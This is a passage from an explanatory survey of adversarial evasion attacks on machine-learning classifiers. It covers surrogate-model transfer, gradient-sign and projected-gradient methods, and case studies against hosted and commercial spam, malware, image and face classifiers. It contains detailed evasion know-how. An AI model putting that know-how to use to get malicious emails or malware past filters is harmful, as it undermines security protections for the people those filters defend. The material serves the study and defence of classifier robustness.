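Here w·x + b is the score and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The shortest path runs parallel to w, so it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. For the surrogate, the distance is 2/√(1.2² + 0.8²) = 1.387, and the step ends at (1.846, 2.231). The surrogate's score there is zero, but the target's is +0.077, so the target still labels the message spam. The message would have to move a total of 1.442 in that direction to reach the target's boundary.

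About half of the shortfall comes from the surrogate's wrong direction, and the rest from its boundary being too close. Even an attacker who knew the target's weights would have to move at least 2/√2 = 1.414, so a step of length 1.387 would have failed in any direction.

A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind, but it has a gradient at every input, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature. Close to the input, the network behaves almost like a linear classifier with the gradient as its weights. The fast gradient sign method relies on this and takes a single step:

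x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ℓ(x, y))

The loss ℓ measures the surrogate's error on input x with its original label y, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of that loss. Every feature moves by the same amount, ε, as in the sign step that Papernot and colleagues used to grow their training set, but here each moves in the direction that increases the loss. If no feature may change by more than ε, this is the best possible step on a linear classifier, because each feature contributes as much as it can. On an image with 784 pixels, many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

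The best step depends on how one measures the size of a change. The table applies three measures to the message at (3, 3).

| What the attacker tries to keep small | Best change, according to the surrogate | Size needed to reach the surrogate's boundary | Target's score there | Size the target requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | Lower x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1.2 to 0.8 | 1.387 | +0.077 | 1.442 |
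| Largest change to any feature | Lower x₁ and x₂ equally | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total change over all features | Lower x₁ only | 1.667 | +0.333 | 2 |

The surrogate's errors most affect the attack that changes only one feature, because it relies on a single weight that the surrogate overestimates by 20%. The sign step uses only the signs of the weights, which the surrogate has right, and for this message the errors in the two weights cancel. They would not cancel exactly from other starting points.

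A single step works less well on a curved boundary, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient ascent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write the update as

x′ ← Π(x + η · ∇A(x, y))

A is the attacker's objective, which for evasion is the surrogate's loss, and η is the step size. The projection Π returns the input to the permitted region if a step takes it outside, for example by making a pixel brighter than white or the total change too large. They repeat the update until the objective stops improving, usually after about a hundred steps. Since the search can get stuck, they also run it a second time, starting from a random input of the opposite class projected into the permitted region.

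No crafting method is best in every case. *Testing the limits* compared four methods on five neural networks and found that vulnerability varied between the networks, with simpler ones sometimes less vulnerable than more complex ones.

### How far past the boundary to go

The earliest formal studies of altering inputs defined the attacker's problem in different ways. In Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack on linear classifiers, discussed earlier, the problem was to find the lowest-cost change that gets an input past the target. According to Sethi and Kantardzic's *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017), Lowd and Meek called the cost of that change the minimal adversarial cost, and measured how hard a classifier is to evade by the number of queries needed to find a nearly optimal change. Their method included a test of which class a given feature favours.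 For example, if two emails differ in a single word and only one goes to the spam folder, the attacker learns whether that word pushes the decision towards spam or away from it.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, fixed the cost instead and looked for the lowest score that the attacker can reach. With x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, d for the distance between them and ĝ for the surrogate's score, the two problems are:

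- Minimum distance: minimise d(x, x′), subject to the classifier labelling x′ legitimate.
- Maximum confidence: minimise ĝ(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max.

If the attacker knows the target exactly, the target misclassifies a minimum-distance example by definition. If the attacker solves the same problem on a surrogate, the result lies on the surrogate's boundary, and the target's label for it depends on which side of the target's boundary it falls. In the worked example, the two boundaries cross at (2, 2). The message at (3, 3) reached the surrogate's boundary at a point where the target still classifies it as spam. A message at (4, 2) would reach it at (2.615, 1.077), where the target's score is −0.308, and would evade the target. An attacker who stops at the surrogate's boundary therefore has roughly an even chance of success, even with this fairly accurate surrogate.

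A maximum-confidence attack moves the message as far as d_max allows. For the message that starts at (3, 3), this lowers the target's score to −0.080 when d_max = 1.5 and to −0.774 when d_max = 2. Biggio and colleagues give another reason to go further, which applies even to an attacker with perfect knowledge. An operator can slightly adjust the threshold to catch examples that barely cross the boundary. In the example, moving the threshold from 0 to −0.1 would catch the message that moved 1.5 but not the one that moved 2.

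Demontis and colleagues say it is widely acknowledged that adversarial examples transfer better when the surrogate misclassifies them with higher confidence, and they use only maximum-confidence attacks. Higher confidence requires a larger change to the input. How far past the surrogate's decision boundary the attacker must push the input depends partly on how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's, which the next section covers.

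### Keeping the input close to ordinary data

A very low surrogate score is not always a good sign. Gradient steps can carry an input into a part of the feature space where the surrogate had no training data. Its score there is close to arbitrary, and so is the target's. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term to the objective that rewards staying close to known legitimate inputs:

minimise ĝ(x′) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ k((x′ − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

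The sum runs over n legitimate inputs xᵢ that the attacker has collected. The function k is largest when x′ equals xᵢ and shrinks as they move apart, at a rate set by h. The sum therefore estimates how dense legitimate inputs are around x′. λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to this density; when λ is zero, the attack follows only the surrogate's score.

They illustrated the effect by altering an image of a 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7. Without the density term, the score fell quickly and the classifier reliably misclassified the image, but the image barely resembled a 7. Adding the term made the score fall more slowly and turned the image into a visible mixture of a 3 and a 7.

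The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files, split equally between training and testing. Each feature counted how often a keyword appeared in the file's structure, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords. Each target's threshold was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files. A white-box attacker nearly always evaded the linear targets after adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker using a surrogate trained on 100 files labelled by the target did only slightly worse.

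The density term made the attack on linear targets less efficient, because the path to the legitimate region is less direct. It helped a great deal against neural networks by giving the attack a direction to follow where the gradient was close to zero. Far from the boundary, a network's score hardly changes with the input, so without the density term the attack stopped after a few steps and the networks looked much more secure than they were.

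These results depend on assumptions that favour the attacker, who knew the features and the type of classifier and drew the 100 files from the same collection as the target's training data. The targets were also small by modern standards. But the experiment is good evidence that a rough surrogate can be enough to alter inputs so that the target misclassifies them, at least when the attacker can guess the type of classifier.

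### What the attacker can change

The PDF attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since deleting an embedded object tends to corrupt the file. Adding objects is easy because the format lets anyone append a new version of the document. The optimisation therefore does not let any feature fall below its original value. Against a linear target, the attack adds the keyword that most strongly indicates a legitimate file until its count reaches the allowed maximum, then moves on to the next.

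Such a constraint can rule out evasion completely. Suppose the worked example counted suspicious words instead of measuring their rate, and the spammer could add words but not delete any. No permitted change would lower either score, so the message at (3, 3) could never get through. The features are actually rates, so the spammer can lower them by adding ordinary words. If the message is 100 words long, adding 60 ordinary words lowers both rates to 1.875 and both scores to −0.25, without changing the sales pitch.

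Demontis and colleagues represent such requirements, including that altered malware must still work, as a set Φ(x) of permitted versions of x. The projection step keeps the modified input inside that set.

Gradient steps also require features that can change by any small amount, but word counts change only by whole numbers. Biggio and colleagues therefore move to the neighbouring permitted input whose change best matches the gradient, provided that the move improves the objective. The attacker must also turn the altered features back into a real file or email. This is straightforward with keyword counts. With more complicated features, such as the frequencies of short character sequences, one change to the file alters many features at once, and there may be no file with exactly the features the attacker wants. Biggio and colleagues suggest altering the file itself at each step and keeping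 the version whose features come closest.

An altered text has to keep its meaning for a human reader. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) uses insertion, modification and removal on the parts of the text that matter most to the classifier. An attacker can find those parts from the model's gradients or, without access to the model, by hiding parts of the text in turn and comparing the outputs. A surrogate gives the attacker gradients without further queries to the target. *Black-Box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) ranks words by importance and makes small character changes to the top-ranked ones. This cut a classifier's accuracy from 99% to 40% on spam and ordinary emails, and from 87% to 26% on film reviews.

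Much of the best-known work on evasion concerns images, where the attacker usually has to keep the change small. In security, a small change is often neither necessary nor sufficient. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity* (2021) notes that malicious inputs in security often look quite different from the training data, while adversarial images differ only slightly from real ones. For example, a malware author doesn't mind if the file doubles in size, but changing a single byte can stop the file from running.

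Sethi and Kantardzic drop the distance limit. Their attacker generates many new inputs by perturbing and blending ones that the target accepts, and can check them on a surrogate before sending any. They want varied inputs because an operator can easily block one that keeps reappearing. But they count an attack as successful whenever the target labels the input legitimate, without checking that it would still do harm. An empty email that reaches the inbox would count as a successful spam attack, so their success rates are best read as an upper limit on what a real attacker could achieve with the same method.

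## Why attacks built on a surrogate transfer to the target

An attack built on a surrogate works only if the target makes the same mistake, even though the two classifiers may come from different algorithms and disagree on a fifth of ordinary inputs. In the spam example, the surrogate's weights were 20% off, yet a slightly longer step in the surrogate's direction got the message past the target. Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over from surrogate to target. It fits the spam example exactly and many experiments roughly, but it fails in some cases that matter for defence.

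### The formula

Let x be an input with correct label y. The target's loss, ℓ(x), grows as the target's score moves towards the wrong label, so the attacker wants to raise this loss. The attacker can't compute ℓ but can compute the surrogate's loss, ℓ̂.

1. Treat the target's loss as a flat slope near x. For a small change δ, ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ. The dot product multiplies the change in each feature by the slope for that feature and adds up the results.
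2. Find the change that most increases the surrogate's loss. If the attacker limits the straight-line size of the change to ε, the best change points along the surrogate's gradient and uses the whole allowance: δ̂ = ε · ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖.
3. Insert that change into the first formula. The target's loss rises by ε · (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖.

A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle θ between them. The length of the surrogate's gradient therefore cancels, leaving

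gain in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

A white-box attacker uses the target's own gradient, so the cosine is 1. The cosine for a surrogate is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that the attacker keeps.

In the spam example, we can take the loss to be minus the score. The gradients are then minus the weights, and the minus signs cancel:

cos θ = (1 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.8) / (√2 × √2.08) = 0.981

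The two gradients are about 11 degrees apart (cosine 0.981). The white-box distance to the target's boundary was 1.414, so the attacker has to move 1.414 / 0.981 = 1.442 in the surrogate's direction, which matches the earlier example.

When the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is small, the attacker needs a step only slightly longer than the white-box step. At 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5 and the step has to be twice as long. At 90 degrees, the attack gains nothing. With many features, a random direction is almost always close to 90 degrees from the target's gradient. On an image with 784 pixels, its cosine is typically about 1/√784, or 0.036, so even a random change with a positive cosine would have to be about 28 times as large as the white-box one. A surrogate with a cosine of only 0.3 reduces that to 3.3 times.

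The formula does not include the surrogate's threshold or the scale of its scores. If the surrogate's threshold is wrong, it gives a wrong estimate of when an input has crossed the target's boundary, but this does not weaken the attack if the attacker uses the whole allowance instead of stopping at the estimated crossing. This is another reason for the maximum-confidence attacks described earlier.

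With the sign step, the attacker gains on each feature where the two gradients have the same sign and loses on each feature where the signs differ. Each gain or loss is proportional to the target's slope on that feature. The spam surrogate has both signs right, so the attacker lost nothing with the sign step.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues use the derivation to define three measures. One is the size of the target's gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖, which depends only on the target. The larger it is, the more a given change can raise the loss. An operator can reduce it through regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small. When Demontis and colleagues regularised a digit-recognition neural network more strongly, its gradients shrank and it made fewer errors under attack.

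Gradient sizes are only comparable between classifiers trained with the same learning algorithm. One reason is that doubling a linear classifier's weights and constant doubles its gradient but changes none of its labels, so the classifier is no easier to evade. In one set of experiments, a weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the classifiers tested but was not the most vulnerable.

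Alignment, the cosine in the formula, describes a pair of classifiers. A researcher who has both can compute it quickly without running an attack, but an attacker can't compute it because that requires the target's gradient.

The third measure, the variability of the surrogate's loss, doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters because real attacks take many steps to increase the surrogate's loss until it reaches a peak. If a surrogate has fitted the quirks of its training sample, its loss may have peaks that no other classifier shares, and an attack that stops at one of them probably won't transfer. Demontis and colleagues measure this variability by training the same kind of surrogate on several samples from the same source and computing the variance of the loss at a given input.

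### Attacks that never query the target

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on images of handwritten 8s and 9s, with an attacker who couldn't query the target. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900, using the true labels instead of the target's outputs. The surrogates therefore learned the same task independently of the target.

The targets came from six learning algorithms: linear and curved support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classification (also linear), neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each algorithm had a complex version with little or no regularisation and a simpler version with more, except that the simpler forests had shallower trees instead. Attacks computed on every type except the forests, which have no usable gradients, were tried on all the targets.

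The attacks transferred to most targets. The simpler surrogates worked about as well when trained on 20% of the surrogate data (1,180 images). An attacker who already has a modest amount of labelled data like the target's may therefore not need to use any queries to copy the target. Queries are more useful to an attacker who has inputs but no labels, or whose target uses categories the operator invented.

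Attacks built on simpler surrogates transferred better on average. The complex surrogates had more variable losses, and their attacks tended to stop at nearby peaks that the targets didn't share. For each of the five algorithms, the difference had a p-value below 0.01, which with ten repetitions is possible only if the simpler surrogate did better every time. The result is therefore solid for these digits, but ten random splits of one dataset are weak evidence about other data.

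The results also matched the formula's prediction about alignment. When the surrogate's gradient was closer to the target's, the attack computed on the surrogate was more similar to the white-box attack and kept more of its effect when transferred.

They repeated the experiment on DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each feature records whether an app has some property, such as a permission or a suspicious web address. They used only the 5,000 most informative features. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but remove none, so that the app would still work. Attacks built on simpler surrogates again transferred better, in nine or all ten of the repetitions, depending on the algorithm.

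Random forests gave opposite results in the two experiments. On the digits, small changes computed on most of the other classifiers fooled the forests. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's output. Training picks such thresholds from values in the data, so a pixel that is black in nearly all images of one class can get a threshold very close to black.

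The digit attack changed almost every pixel a little, so it was likely to cross a fragile threshold in every tree. The malware attack changed at most 30 of 5,000 features, so it was unlikely to affect all the trees, and the forests were much harder to evade. A forest's resistance to transferred attacks depends heavily on whether the attacker can change many features at once.

### Surrogate accuracy is a poor guide

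An attacker who can't measure alignment can be badly misled by judging a surrogate on how often its labels are right or how often they match the target's, as two variants of the spam surrogate show.

- The surrogate x₁ + x₂ − 6 has the target's weights but the wrong constant. It disagrees with the target on every email whose two rates add up to between 4 and 6. Its cosine is nevertheless 1, so its attacks point in the best possible direction.
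- Suppose that the two kinds of suspicious word always appear equally often in real emails. The surrogate 2x₁ − 4 then matches the target on every real email. But it ignores x₂, its cosine is 0.707, and the attacker has to move 2 instead of 1.414.

In the second case, real emails don't show which word matters, so testing the surrogate on them can't reveal its mistake. The attack moves the message away from ordinary emails, where the mistake makes the attack less likely to succeed.

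Most of the experimental evidence comes from Papernot and colleagues, who computed attacks on the nine surrogate digit classifiers mentioned earlier, changing each pixel's value by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, transfer is the share of altered images that the target misclassified. Convolutional layers, which the target also had, scan an image for small local patterns.

| Surrogate's architecture | Accuracy | Transfer |
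|---|---|---|
| Same as the target's | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| Five others with convolutional layers | 74.67% to 79.19% | 61.17% to 65.95% |
| Three without convolutional layers | 68.99% to 71.25% | 43.48% to 54.45% |

Across the nine surrogates, the correlation between accuracy and transfer is about 0.88, but it comes from the differences between the three groups. Among the five surrogates in the middle row, the most accurate transferred at 64.28% and the least accurate at 63.44%. Among the three in the last row, the most accurate transferred worst. In this experiment, accuracy mainly reflects how closely the surrogate's architecture resembles the target's.

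Comparisons within a single architecture are more informative. When Papernot and colleagues tripled the step size used to generate the surrogate's training images, its accuracy changed by at most 3%, but the transfer rate for attacks that changed pixels by 0.25 fell from 22.35% to 10.82%. Their traffic-sign experiment included two surrogates with the same architecture. One started from 1,000 images and was 71.42% accurate, and the other started from 500 and was 60.12% accurate. A third surrogate, with a different architecture, was also 71.42% accurate. When attacks changed pixels by 0.3, all three surrogates had transfer rates between 64.24% and 69.03%, and the least accurate did at least as well as the others.

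Three surrogates are too few to show that accuracy never matters. A surrogate that has learned nothing will not have useful gradients, and one that reproduces the target's scores everywhere is as good as white-box access. Between those extremes, the most accurate surrogate may not be the one whose attacks transfer best.

The choice also matters less when the attacker can make large changes. With changes of 0.25 per pixel, the larger step size halved transfer, but at 0.5 the difference was about three percentage points (82.07% against 85.22%). The gap between architectures also shrank, and with large enough changes the eight surrogate architectures that differed from the target's all reached transfer rates of 72% to 80%.

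Papernot and colleagues also compared the signs of the surrogates' gradients directly with the target's, because agreement in sign is what matters for their attack. Every surrogate's signs matched the target's far more often than chance would explain. The match was closest in the middle of the image, where the digits are, and improved as the surrogate was trained further. Surrogates whose attacks transferred less well matched the target on fewer pixels.

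### Defended surrogates and larger surrogates

Regularisation makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes and also a better surrogate, so adversarial training might do the same. This defence trains a classifier on altered inputs with their correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the alterations. Two recent projects tested defended image classifiers as surrogates and reached opposite conclusions about how well the attacks transfer to undefended targets.

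Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each with and without adversarial training. To attack the models, they altered 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 models, using publicly available defended classifiers. They allowed changes of up to 4 on ImageNet and up to 8 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They ranked the defended models by their resistance to a white-box attack and used the worst, median and best as surrogates.

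The next table gives the target's average accuracy on the altered images, so lower accuracy means better transfer. In the results from Fenaux and colleagues, the defended surrogate is the median one, and the figures are averages over the nine attacks.

| Surrogate | Target | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 32.88% | 42.57% | 22.59% |
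| Defended | Undefended | 26.58% | 67.62% | 73.17% |
| Undefended | Defended | 48.09% | 69.96% | 85.18% |
| Defended | Defended | 13.16% | 67.44% | 78.72% |

Awad et al. and Fenaux et al. both found that a defended surrogate works better than an undefended one against a defended target, but the advantage on ImageNet was 35 percentage points in the first study and under 3 in the second. Their results conflict for undefended targets, where defended surrogates were somewhat better in the first study and far worse in the second.

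The protocols differ in several ways that could explain this. Awad and colleagues allowed changes four times as large as the other project's on ImageNet, and eight times as large as those their defended models had been trained to resist. They also used a single attack, designed to transfer between architectures. Neither project varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause is unknown. If the size of the change is responsible, the linear formula can't explain the result, because under that formula the better-aligned surrogate is better at any size.

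The attack method alone can make a large difference. LGV, one of the nine attacks, trains the surrogate further before using it. With the median defended surrogate, LGV reduced undefended CIFAR-10 targets to 8% accuracy, while none of the other eight attacks got them below 70%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training undoes the surrogate's defence.

For small changes, their results are the better evidence because they cover many more models and attacks. An attacker facing an undefended target should then do better with an undefended surrogate. Where large changes are acceptable, the results of Awad and colleagues may still apply. Awad and colleagues suggest that attacks built on defended models transfer well because these models rely on broad features that many classifiers share, such as an ostrich's head and legs instead of the texture of its feathers. This is more a plausible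 hypothesis than a tested explanation, because their evidence is maps of which pixels influenced a few classifiers.

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether, among defended models, the more robust ones make better surrogates. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of these ten as a surrogate to attack all the other defended models. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the experiment makes a strong relationship unlikely but can't exclude a moderate one. The result is compatible with that of Awad and colleagues, who compared defended surrogates with undefended ones.

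In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) found that attacks transferred consistently better from the higher-capacity of two surrogates, which seems at first to contradict the advantage of simple surrogates. They attacked classifiers that identify an application from the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection. They trained a generator to pad and delay packets until a surrogate misclassified the connection as a chosen application, then tested it on other classifiers. The higher-capacity surrogate was a Transformer called UniNet, and the other was a recurrent network called FastFlow. Against one target, for example, the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time with UniNet as the surrogate and 72.6% with FastFlow.

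Demontis and colleagues compared simple and complex versions of the same kind of model, while Wu and colleagues compared two architectures that differ in much more than capacity. UniNet may simply respond to the same traffic patterns as the targets do. Testing the effect of capacity would require large and small versions of one architecture.

The success rates also depend on the generator knowing all 30 packets in advance. When it had to alter each packet before seeing the next, average success fell from 82.0% to 33.2% on one dataset and from 81.8% to 5.6% on another. Success was also 6 to 14 percentage points lower against a separately trained classifier than against the surrogate, even though the two had the same architecture.

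Resembling the target was the most consistent advantage a surrogate had in these experiments. The best of the nine digit surrogates shared the target's architecture, and Fenaux and colleagues found that the best surrogates were usually defended if the target was defended and undefended if it was not. Awad and colleagues likewise found strong transfer between smaller and larger members of the same model family, even without adversarial training. Regularisation is an exception, since simpler surrogates did better on average whether or not the target was simple. An attacker can also choose the surrogate's regularisation without knowing anything about the target.

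### Where the linear account stops holding

The formula uses only the target's gradient at the original input. Demontis and colleagues expect it to hold for small changes, and for larger ones if the target's loss curves little. The spam target is linear, so the formula is exact for any size of change to the message. A neural network's gradient changes with the input, so the cosine at the original input predicts transfer less accurately as the changes get larger.

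The formula also implies that an attack computed on a surrogate can never beat a white-box attack of the same size, because a cosine can't exceed 1, but experiments have produced exceptions. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist changes of 0.15 per pixel and attacked it with changes of 0.3. A sign step computed on the classifier itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, compared with 38.54% for one computed on a surrogate.

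They attribute such cases to the defence flattening the target's loss near its training images, which makes the gradient there a poor guide to where the boundary lies. The surrogate's loss is not flattened in this way, so its gradient is more useful, even for attacking the target. Demontis and colleagues found that surrogate attacks sometimes beat white-box attacks in poisoning too, and suggest that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to better solutions. An operator who tests a classifier only with attacks that use its own gradients can therefore underestimate the risk.

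The formula also fails for decision trees and random forests. Their scores change only in jumps, so the gradient and the predicted gain are zero almost everywhere. The digit forests were still easy to fool because many of the jumps were very close to the original inputs.

The derivation restricts only the total size of the change, but an attacker may also face limits on individual features. A malware author who can only add features often can't follow the surrogate's gradient, and transfer then depends on alignment over just the features they can change. This can help the attacker. If a spammer could lower only x₁, they would choose the same change using a surrogate with badly wrong weights as they would using the target, provided the surrogate had the sign of that one weight right.

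## Evasion results against hosted classifiers, with and without a surrogate

The first attacks on hosted classifiers, in 2016, succeeded on 79% to 98% of inputs. Later tests on commercial image services had average success rates between 6% and 23%. The difference in targets explains only part of that gap, because the later tests also used harder images, smaller changes and a different definition of success.

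### Three hosted digit classifiers

Besides the MetaMind digit classifier described earlier, Papernot and colleagues attacked one hosted by Amazon and one by Google. They trained all three in their own accounts on MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, so no real users depended on them. The services chose the training method and kept the models hidden. Amazon returned probabilities as well as labels, but the researchers discarded the probabilities to test an attacker who could see only labels.

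Papernot and colleagues altered 10,000 test images with a single gradient-sign step on a surrogate, changing each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the images when the surrogate was built from collected digits (9,600 queries) and 78.72% when it was built from hand-drawn digits (6,400 queries).

The attacks on Amazon and Google started from 100 collected digits and tried two kinds of surrogate. The last row gives results with the query-saving refinements described earlier.

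| Queries | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

Their main results are evasion rates of 96.19% against Amazon's classifier and 88.94% against Google's, each using 800 queries. At the price Amazon charged Tramèr and colleagues, 800 queries would cost 8 cents.

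Amazon's model was an easy target. Amazon disclosed in its documentation that the service trained a logistic regression, and Papernot and colleagues had found in laboratory tests that attacks transfer between logistic regressions more than 94% of the time, even when each is trained on a separate set of 10,000 digits. An attacker with that many labelled digits could probably have fooled Amazon's model about as often without sending any training queries. The surrogate attack needed only 100 digits and 800 answers from Amazon's model instead of the 10,000 labelled digits.

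The changes were also large. These images show white strokes (1) on a black background (0). An attacker allowed to change every pixel by 0.3 could darken the strokes to 0.7 and lighten the background to 0.3, which leaves 40% of the contrast. With changes of 0.5, they could turn every image the same flat grey, which no classifier could label. The digits are still readable at 0.3, but success depends heavily on how large a change is allowed. In the step-size experiment described earlier, transfer was 22% at 0.25 and 85% at 0.5.

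### Attacks on security products

In 2019, researchers at the company Silent Break Security copied part of Proofpoint's email filter. The filter left its scores in email headers, the technical lines that travel with a message, according to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. The researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a talk at the 2019 DerbyCon conference as a source.

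The headers contained several scores. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces the MITRE record, the researchers picked one that correlated with the others and trained a small neural network to predict it from the words in an email. They then found words that raised or lowered the network's score and used them to write malicious emails that the real filter scored as safer.

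Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this flaw mattered, arguing that the copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a second engine that adapted to each recipient in real time. The company rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, counting a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. The rating therefore covers the leaked scores but not any spam that got through because of them.

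Proofpoint's remedies were changes that customers could make to their own settings, and it announced no change to the scoring model. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, a customer's mail server could send back a bounce message containing the scores. Proofpoint advised customers to reject such emails before they reached that server, and said they could also remove the score header with no loss of protection.

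The researchers copied a deployed filter's score and used the copy to improve their emails' scores on the live filter. Because the copied score correlated with the others, the emails probably got safer scores on those too. But the case record has no delivery rate, so we don't know how many malicious emails would have reached an inbox behind the second engine.

MITRE also records an attack on a Kaspersky antimalware product. The product extracts features from a file on the user's computer and sends them to a classifier in the cloud. Researchers labelled a collection of files with the product's verdicts and trained a surrogate on them. They also reverse-engineered the software on the computer to learn which features the classifier used, one of the harder things for an outside attacker to find out. Most of the malware files they altered using the surrogate evaded the real product and kept their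 harmful content.

In a third case, a red team (people who attack a system to test it) queried a commercial face identification service solely to find out which people it could recognise. The team trained a surrogate on public data, used it to design a pattern, and printed this as a patch that made the service misidentify people as intended. All three attacks worked, but catalogues like this one rarely include failed attempts, so the cases are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

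### Commercial image services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, measured attack success rates on four commercial services. They combined different surrogates and nine attack methods into 180 settings, and applied each setting to the same 200 photographs. They trained the surrogates on about 5,000 public photographs in ten classes, without using the services' outputs. Some surrogates started from a network already trained on all of ImageNet.

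The table gives averages for surrogates from the ResNet family, a common type of image classifier. The last column counts responses that included the wrong label the surrogate had given.

| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% |

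On a second task, classifying faces as male or female, average success was between 2.8% and 11.7% on the three services that offered it.

Part of the drop from the 2016 figures arises because the services can return several labels for one image. For one photograph of a baseball, Amazon returned "Sports" at 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. Mao and colleagues decided by hand which labels were acceptable for each class, and counted an attack as successful only if no acceptable label remained above a confidence threshold (50% for Google and Amazon, 10% for the other two). A more generous list of acceptable labels would have lowered the success rates, so Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures.

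The 2022 attackers also knew less about their targets. The 2016 targets' training images and most of the surrogates' seeds came from MNIST, while the commercial services were trained on far larger private collections. The 2022 figures also combine good and bad attacks. The ResNet attacks succeeded 14% of the time on average across the four services, but the two best methods reached 21% to 22%.

Both of those methods take a single step, and each did better than its many-step counterpart, probably because a single sign step changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, while an attack with many steps often ends with a smaller total change. Across the attacks, the correlation between success and the Euclidean size of the change was above 0.8.

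Mao and colleagues then tested the effect of perturbation size alone. They raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 at random and kept the first pattern that fooled a surrogate, giving up after 1,000 tries. This noise succeeded 39.1% of the time on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon, an average of 29%. It did about as well as the single sign step, which follows a surrogate's gradient and averaged 21% with ResNet surrogates and 31% with surrogates from the older VGG family.

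The linear formula from the previous section can't explain this. The photographs had 512 × 512 pixels in three colours, or 786,432 values, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.001 with the target's gradient. The noise probably worked by degrading the photographs, as poor light or a bad camera might. Keeping only noise that fooled a surrogate probably also favoured photographs that were already hard to classify. A test of a surrogate attack therefore needs a comparison with random noise of the same size, because noise alone may have caused some of the evasions.

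These rates describe the services as they were at the time. Amazon said even then that it kept training its service on new data.

### Searching the target's boundary directly

An attacker with label-only access can also search along the target's decision boundary without a surrogate. An example is the earlier spam target, x₁ + x₂ − 4, with the message at (3, 3).

1. The attacker starts from any email that the target labels legitimate, such as (0, 3).
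2. They find the boundary between it and the message by repeated halving. The crossing is at (1, 3), a distance of 2 from the message.
3. From there they send emails with slightly more or less of each kind of suspicious word. The target labels the emails with less as legitimate and the emails with more as spam, so the direction into the legitimate region is to lower both features equally.
4. They move that way to (0, 2), then halve again along the line back to the message. The new crossing is at (1.5, 2.5), a distance of 1.58.

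A second round of steps 3 and 4 ends at (1.75, 2.25), at a distance of 1.46. The shortest possible distance is 1.41. The search takes 38 queries, with ten halvings each time and four test emails per round.

HopSkipJump, a widely used attack, works roughly like this but uses random test steps instead of the four chosen ones. The older Boundary Attack skips the estimate in step 3. It tries random moves along the boundary and keeps those that bring the input closer to the original without changing the label.

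The cost grows with the number of features. If the attacker sends n random test steps from a point on a flat boundary in d dimensions, the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is about

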